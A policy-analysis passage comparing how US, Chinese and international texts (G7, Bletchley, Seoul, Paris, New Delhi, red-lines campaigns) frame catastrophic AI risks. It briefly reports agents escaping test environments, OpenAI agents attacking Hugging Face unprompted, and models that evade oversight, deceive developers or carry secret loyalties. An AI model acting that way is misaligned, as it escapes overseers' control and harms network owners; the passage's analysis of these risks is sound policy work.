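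The 2024 framework warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It described automated discovery of software flaws as a similar danger. Both warnings closely follow the wording of Biden's order, except that the framework lists missiles instead of radiological weapons. The 2025 version explained the weapons risk more fully, saying that models learn from enormous collections of text that include some weapons theory, so terrorists might extract knowledge that existing controls were meant to keep from them.

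The Chinese frameworks give political and social stability a place it has in no American document, covering false information, manipulation of public opinion and interference in a country's internal affairs. They also list bias with the other risks. The 2024 version put the loss-of-control scenario under ethical risks, near discrimination, rather than separating the two as American and British officials did. The 2025 version proposed grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it operates, without setting a threshold for deaths.

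In May 2026 China's internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers should improve their ability to detect improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it, and should leave users with the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning, manipulation of algorithms and system vulnerabilities. They treat loss of control much more as an ordinary engineering problem than as a struggle for power between humans and machines, which is more useful to a company. They would cover an agent that deleted a customer's database, whether or not the agent was self-aware.

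Chinese leaders have since repeated the concern in public. In July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". In August, a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, said China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. The same month, Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with military AI because it could lead to miscalculation or an arms race.

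### Where the two lists agree and differ

AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quotes the investor Kevin Xu as seeing "more similarities than differences" between the two countries on AI safety. Much of what they list is similar. They differ mainly in what they mean by the words and which rules companies have to obey.

| Category | US federal policy | Chinese policy |
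|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Named in 2023 and 2025, partly in the 2026 accord; now voluntary for developers | Named in both frameworks, which are advisory |
| Cyberattacks | Named in every document; voluntary testing, backed by criminal law | Named in the frameworks; infrastructure operators have binding duties |
| Loss of oversight | Named in 2023; only unintended hacking in the 2026 accord | Named in the frameworks and agent guidelines |
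| Authoritarian control | Mostly a danger from foreign rivals | Not named; binding rules protect the state's own authority |
| Bias | A separate subject in 2023, reduced in 2025 | On the same list as loss of control; binding content rules also cover it |

The two governments agree on weapons because neither wants a terrorist to get expert help, and neither gains if the other's models provide it. On infrastructure, they use similar words, but each is describing threats from the other. Under the American plan, CAISI was to look for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems that American infrastructure might rely on. Chen named American models as the threat to Chinese infrastructure. Officials in both countries could therefore agree that attacks on power grids are catastrophic and still find it hard to share details of any flaw they discovered.

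"Control" is the most ambiguous of the shared terms. Both governments worry, with reason, about agents that get out of their test environments. In August, the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment built by the UK's AI Security Institute, weeks after OpenAI's agents had escaped theirs. But in Chinese technology policy, "controllable" has also long meant that a technology does not depend on foreign suppliers. And "human control" does not specify which humans. If a local official ordered a model to list everyone who had complained about a factory and the model refused, the official could call this a loss of control, while someone worried about authoritarian control would call it a safeguard. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic's restrictions is somewhat like the official's, although American courts could rule against the government.

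The difference is widest on political stability. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public must not produce content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment before launch. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments lists 31 kinds of risk, most of them about content. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

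A model could give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still meet that part of the standard. That may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but 100 correct answers about making a pathogen would be a disaster. The assessment is the nearest thing in either country to a compulsory national check before release, and it mainly measures what a chatbot writes to the public. China's frameworks describe catastrophic risks vividly, but what they say about those risks has much less legal force. The Cybersecurity Law has mentioned monitoring and assessing AI risks since January 2026, but only in general terms.

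The United States, by contrast, has no federal rule that controls a chatbot's political opinions in general, though the Action Plan recommended that the government buy only models it considered free of ideological bias. It also has no general federal rule requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks, so the binding duties come from the states.

### Voluntary and binding rules

Supporters of voluntary rules argue that the technology changes faster than any legislature can respond. The June order lets officials revise their classified test without waiting for Congress, and the accord lets companies improve their methods as they learn. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including innovation in safety. Companies may also share more information with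 officials who can't punish them for what it reveals.

Trump's own argument is about competition with China. He said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and that the contest has no second place. Delay could harm national security. But Chinese services aimed at the public already go through an assessment before launch, and Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the American frontier. A short compulsory test for a few dangers is therefore unlikely to decide the race by itself.

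The argument against relying on promises is also about competition, but between companies. In a hypothetical case, a developer might expect to lose $300 million in sales if it alone delays a model for a month to fix its safeguards, because customers will move to a rival, but only $30 million if every developer has to delay under the same conditions. A company that sincerely wants to be careful could easily skip the delay in the first situation and accept it in the second. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made this point about the accord when he called for liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that drive unsafe decisions.

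Voluntary rules also don't cover developers that don't sign them, such as Reflection, which can't recall its open-weight models after release. A signatory's next chief executive may care less about the promise than the one who made it. The public seems unconvinced that companies will regulate themselves. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll shortly before the accord, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

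With binding rules, legislators could choose the wrong test, and a government could threaten to block the models of a company it dislikes. But the absence of a statute did not protect Anthropic from export controls in June. A "voluntary" framework gives companies less freedom than it appears to if officials can respond to a refusal with export controls. A law that specified the dangers it covered and the evidence required, and gave companies a quick right of appeal, would limit officials as well as developers.

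Congress could let companies and testers keep working out voluntarily how best to measure uplift or detect deception, since the methods change every few months, and pass a statute requiring the few things that shouldn't depend on goodwill. The accord's signatories have already agreed to outside audits, so legislators could begin by making those compulsory for every frontier developer and requiring auditors to report serious failures to the government.

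## How international discussions have framed the categories

Since 2023, governments have tried to agree on which dangers of frontier AI to address together, because national laws cannot keep foreign open-weight models off citizens' computers. Most of the resulting texts are voluntary, so their wording matters mainly because officials and companies reuse it in domestic laws and policies.

### The G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration

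On 30 October 2023, the day of President Biden's executive order, the seven large democracies of the G7 released a voluntary code for AI developers. The full text is in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Developers who test their models should pay attention, "as appropriate", to seven risks:

- help with CBRN weapons, including for non-state actors;
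- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws;
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights;
- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to "an entire city" or community.

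This list is wider than any that the later summits produced, and includes both bias and nuclear weapons. It also includes threats to democracy, which come close to authoritarian control, but its examples are disinformation and loss of privacy rather than coups. The chain-reaction item describes how harm spreads, whatever the cause, so it would cover a blackout that began with a utility's own faulty software. The code also acknowledges that developers may want to include offensive cyber skills in a model because defenders need them. Its main weakness is the phrase "as appropriate", which lets each company decide which of the seven risks to test for.

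Two days later Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration covers bias, fairness and privacy in one paragraph and frontier AI in the next. It divides the frontier dangers into "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that amplify disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

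The declaration names the fields of cybersecurity and biotechnology but doesn't specify what would have to go wrong in either. It doesn't mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. This vagueness probably made it easier for both China and the United States to sign. The declaration is broader than the laws that followed in one respect, because it counts "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities as frontier AI. That could cover the biological design tools that California's SB 53 misses.

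### What the Seoul ministers named and left out

Ministers at the next summit, the AI Seoul Summit in South Korea in May 2024, were far more specific. They named two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. The first is giving non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. The second is evading human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating or adapting without human permission.

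Ministers drew on existing international law for the weapons clause, citing UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. This explains why the statement concentrates on terrorists rather than armies. The statement's omission of nuclear weapons also looks deliberate, because the resolution covers them.

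The statement doesn't mention cyberattacks. The nearest phrase, "malicious adversarial attacks", refers to people attacking a model, for example by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. The statement doesn't rule cyberattacks out, since the ministers wrote only that severe risks "could be posed by" the two capabilities they named. The omission is still strange. Governments run hacking operations themselves and may not have wanted to call the ability a severe risk, but many of the same governments had named cybersecurity at Bletchley six months earlier. The omission looks worse now because cyberattacks have become the category with the best evidence of real harm.

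Ministers from 27 countries signed in Seoul, along with the EU. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time. Chinese officials still took part in the discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

### The promise of shared thresholds

The ministers also promised to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they wouldn't release a model, while countries would together decide where risks became severe.

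Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, had made their own commitments the day before, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) required each company to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how the company chose them and describe what it would do if a model's risks reached them. In extreme cases, the company would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

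The commitments don't list any dangers, so a company could in principle have kept them with a framework that covered cyberattacks and ignored pathogens. Each company set its own limits, though it was to consult "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate.

Shared thresholds would have addressed this. Larkfield, the hypothetical company from the first section, added filters because its model's uplift of 30 percentage points exceeded its own limit of 20. A competitor in another country could have set its limit at 40 points, explained its reasoning, and released an equally dangerous model without filters. Both companies would have kept the Seoul commitments. If the two governments had agreed on a limit of 20 points, the competitor would have had to add filters too.

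No such agreement followed, and neither the statement from the French summit nor the one from New Delhi a year later contained thresholds. The companies did somewhat better, but *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports that several signatories had still not published their frameworks in early 2026.

Part of the difficulty was scientific, because there was no agreed way to measure uplift in 2024 and the best laboratory trial since then was too small to settle the question. But California's legislators set thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion without waiting for the science, so governments could have agreed on provisional figures too. The change of summit host and a new American president, who took office three weeks before the French summit, probably mattered more.

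SB 53 and the European code carried the Seoul approach into law. Both require large developers to publish frameworks much like the ones the 16 companies promised, and companies now face consequences if they ignore that duty. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the commitments in 2024 but warned that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

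### Paris: a wider agenda and two refusals

France dropped "safety" from the summit's title and called it the AI Action Summit. A few days before it opened in February 2025, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the closing statement and observed that it "barely mentions AI risks". The summit's final *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and the public interest. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments companies made there, and promises further work on risks to the integrity of information. It doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but it warns against market concentration, an economic concern related to authoritarian control.

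According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the summit's declaration. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Britain objected partly because it found the text too weak. Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the text, but that it had not provided enough practical clarity on global governance or dealt adequately with "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

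Satisfying both the British and US governments would have been hard. Shared thresholds for AI help with weapons might have won Britain's support, but they would have required more international coordination, which the Trump administration was resisting.

Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris also showed how differently governments think about authoritarian control. He warned that accepting cheap technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. The danger was real, since a foreign supplier could spy on a network it had built. But he was describing what a rival might do, and no rival would sign a declaration written in those terms.

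### New Delhi: no mention of risk

About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain and the EU, endorsed the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) covers computing resources, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, pointed out that the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. On security, the declaration states that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recommends technical solutions, suitable policy frameworks and voluntary measures led by industry.

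CEPA attributes the long list of endorsers to how little the text asks of them. The American position supports this. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the United States endorsed the declaration after refusing to sign in Paris. The declaration contains no global rules, so the United States could endorse it even though Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said in New Delhi that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI".

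Companies also promised less. In New Delhi, they committed to sharing anonymised information about how people use AI and to testing models in more languages. Time reported that these commitments made no overt mention of what earlier summits had tried to coordinate. Meanwhile, leaders of some of these companies were giving speeches about how close they were to much more powerful systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that early superintelligence could be a couple of years away and proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but anyone with access to a model can copy it and leave the original unchanged.

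There is a good case for the wider agenda. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and their people may lose more from having no access to AI than from a risk they can do little about. The Bletchley summit would have given Fiji, or Malawi's neighbours in southern Africa, very little to negotiate over. Language models that work poorly in a country's main language are also a problem, and testing models in more languages could expose safeguards that work only in English.

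The drawback is that the summits had been the main regular occasion for American, Chinese and European ministers to discuss catastrophic risks together. India could have kept a short session and a separate text on frontier risks for the countries that wanted one, as the Seoul summit had separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies. Switzerland, which hosts the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could still do this.

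### How the International AI Safety Report sorts the risks

The countries at Bletchley commissioned a regular scientific review of general-purpose AI, and that review has kept its focus on risk. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but that the experts had full discretion over the contents.

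The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks by their cause. Malicious use covers harm that people intend. Malfunctions cover harm from the system's own failures or behaviour. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across a society, even if nobody misuses it and it works as intended. The four categories fit this scheme unevenly:

| Category | Place in the 2026 report |
|---|---|
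| Weapons of mass destruction | Malicious use, under "biological and chemical risks" |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use |
| Loss of oversight | Malfunctions, under "loss of control" |
| Authoritarian control | No section of its own |

Radiological and nuclear weapons have no section either, which matches the Seoul statement and most of the evidence. Placing cyberattacks only under malicious use is a more serious problem, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without malicious instructions five months after the report came out. That attack would also belong under malfunctions.

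Authoritarian control is difficult to place. It could be malicious use, as when a general plans a coup with AI, or something closer to a systemic risk, as when a population slowly loses its ability to resist because the state has automated its police. The report's two sections on systemic risks cover other subjects. One is about effects on jobs, and the other, on "risks to human autonomy", is mainly about individuals who rely too heavily on AI for thinking or companionship, which can happen in a free country too. The section on influence and manipulation covers one of the tools an autocrat could use, but not the seizure of power itself.

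The first full edition, in January 2025, had separate sections on bias and market concentration, but the 2026 edition has no heading for either. The narrower structure suits a report about emerging risks. The experts may have judged the evidence on coups too thin for a scientific review, but they included loss of control, where the evidence for a catastrophe was also indirect. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups had appeared ten months before the 2026 edition, so they had at least an argument to assess.

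### Red lines and the scientists' dialogues

More than 200 scientists and public figures have asked governments for prohibitions instead of lists of risks. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, they launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system or user may cross, with a way to verify and enforce them.

The campaign left governments to set the exact limits but suggested examples that relate to all four categories. The examples included AI that helps to build weapons of mass destruction, cyber agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that replicate themselves or that nobody can shut down, and the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

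A smaller group of researchers had drawn up red lines earlier. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Western and Chinese scientists, among them Bengio and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval;
- act to gain undue power and influence;
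- help people to make weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself;
- consistently deceive its developers or regulators about its capabilities or its tendency to cross the other lines.

The dialogues have continued, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a further statement from London in April 2026.

The Beijing list is closer to something engineers could test. It is also more limited politically, because all five lines restrict what AI systems do. The line about power covers a system that seeks power for itself, but not an obedient system that gathers power for a president. The 2025 campaign's examples of surveillance and social scoring do restrict governments. Chinese and Western scientists could agree on the Beijing list partly because agreeing did not require either side to criticise a state.

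Red lines raise many of the same problems as severity thresholds, although they sound clearer. The Beijing line on cyberattacks concerns what a system can do. Two OpenAI models have now broken into a hardened test network without human help, so one could argue that developers have crossed this line with products already on sale. OpenAI could answer that its safeguards stop customers from using the ability, or that the test is weak evidence about serious damage because nobody was responding to alarms.

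Governments could try to avoid that argument by banning only actual unauthorised intrusions. Without exceptions, such a ban would have made Anthropic a violator because of its misconfigured tests. An exception for accidents would again require someone to set a threshold, in this case for how many accidents are too many. A red line is most useful where the behaviour is easy to recognise and has little legitimate use, such as a model copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control.

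### The United Nations and the G20

The UN has created two bodies that could eventually take over some of the summits' work. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) traces both to General Assembly resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about the risks, opportunities and social effects of AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all member states a place to discuss it. The Dialogue's first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026, and another for New York in 2027. The New Delhi declaration mentioned neither body, which DFRLab takes as a sign that international efforts are developing in isolation from each other.

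The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published its *Preliminary Report*, but it has no power to set rules. The resolution asks for policy-relevant summaries that don't prescribe policy, and it confines both bodies to non-military uses. The panel can therefore tell governments how strong the evidence is that models help novices with pathogens, but it can't limit how much help models may give. The UN's great advantage is that countries with no frontier developer have a seat there, whereas summit hosts choose whom to invite. Its disadvantage is that the countries with the most frontier developers have the least reason to let other countries decide.

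American officials have preferred the G20, which the United States chairs in 2026. In early September its members, including China and Russia, backed an American framework that favours existing regulators over new AI agencies, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). *The AI Prosperity Compact* (US Commerce Department, 2026), a pledge issued the same week, is about training workers and creating jobs, and names no catastrophic risk.

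### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The most useful agreement on catastrophic risk would be between the United States and China, because their companies build most of the leading models. Their one precedent is a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is narrow and hard to verify, but it addresses both weapons of mass destruction and loss of oversight, and it serves both governments because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war.

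AI was also expected to be a main subject when Xi visited Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that, before the visit, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV called leading American models "distorted", accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology, and singled out Anthropic.

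This suspicion has some basis. In June the US government had used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest models, citing security. A safety rule that only American companies can meet would also protect those companies from foreign competition. An agreement is more likely to last if both countries' developers have to pass the same tests.

A modest agreement could deal with accidents that cross borders. For example, agents from an American company's internal test might break into a Chinese port operator's network. Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and might reasonably assume the US government had ordered it. If the company had to tell Washington within an hour, and Washington had a direct line to Beijing, officials could explain what had happened before anyone retaliated. Neither government would have to reveal a software flaw or trust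 the other's motives in general. This would work only if the company quickly noticed what its agents were doing, but in July 2026 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, proposed an international agreement for the country's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and four "guardrails":

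1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham's main worry was recursive self-improvement, and he had asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

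The proposal returns to the concerns raised at Bletchley and Seoul, but in a different order. Loss of oversight comes first, and only the phrase about bad actors covers weapons and cyberattacks. Burnham treated cyberattacks mainly as a domestic matter and promised stricter security rules for essential services after a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that appeared to involve AI.

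Governments could probably agree on the principle. Xi told a conference in July that AI should always remain under human control, which is almost exactly what Burnham wants governments to endorse. The second and third guardrails, prompt incident reports and independent checks, would be much harder to negotiate. Rivals would learn from the reports what a country's best models can do, and the checks would require inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing trust. American companies accepted outside audits in the accord of September 2026, but those auditors report to company boards, and accepting foreign inspectors would be very different.

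Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on this but needs the United States and China to take part. One way to start would be for institutes in several countries to run the same tests on their own companies' models and share only whether each model passed. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

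### Why authoritarian control is harder to agree on

As the group of signatories grew, the references to democracy disappeared.

| Text | Backed by | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of oversight | Authoritarian control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, 2023 | The G7 | All four types | Yes | Self-replication | Partly, as threats to democratic values |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Biotechnology" | "Cybersecurity" | "Issues of control" | No |
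| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological | No | Evading human oversight | No |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | No | No | No | Only market concentration |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | No | No | No | No |

The clearest comparison is between two texts that different groups of governments issued in Seoul on consecutive days. On 21 May 2024, in a declaration at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU called for cooperation to protect and promote democratic values. All ten countries were G7 members or close partners. On 22 May, ministers from a larger group that included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda issued the statement on severe risks, which mentions human rights and fundamental freedoms but not democracy.

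The New Delhi declaration, whose endorsers include Iran, Cuba and Myanmar, no longer mentions human rights either. It refers to national sovereignty and national laws. It still uses the word "democratic", but only in phrases about giving more countries access to AI.

Governments find the weapons and oversight categories easier because the danger comes from someone or something else. A terrorist with a pathogen or a model that nobody can switch off threatens Saudi Arabia as much as France. Governments also had treaties and a Security Council resolution on weapons to copy from. Authoritarian control is a danger that governments may pose to their own people. A text that defined it properly would describe how some signatories already use AI and might restrict what others want to do. The Paris statement, like those of earlier summits, applies only to civil uses of AI, so it would not have covered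 an army planning a coup even if it had named the danger.

The other categories are not necessarily easy to agree on, since the signatories in Paris and New Delhi left those out too. Governments that agree on human control may also mean different things by it. Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", but his four guardrails don't require this. If they did, China and Saudi Arabia, both G20 members, would find it hard to sign.

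Democracies could insist on such a clause, but they would then lose China from an agreement on pathogens and runaway agents. That would be a mistake, because a pathogen released in one country can kill people in all of them. They would do better to negotiate on authoritarian control separately, through the G7 or the Council of Europe's convention, and to avoid wording in the wider agreement that an autocrat could cite as approval. For example, "meaningful human oversight under the law" is a little safer than "human control".

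Within this category, a shared ban on secret loyalties in AI models might still attract wide support. A model secretly loyal to its maker or to a foreign state threatens any government that buys it, elected or not. Chinese and American officials already claim that each other's models serve hidden interests. A ban with common detection methods would protect dictators along with everyone else, but it would also make it harder for a company or a foreign power to take over a democracy.
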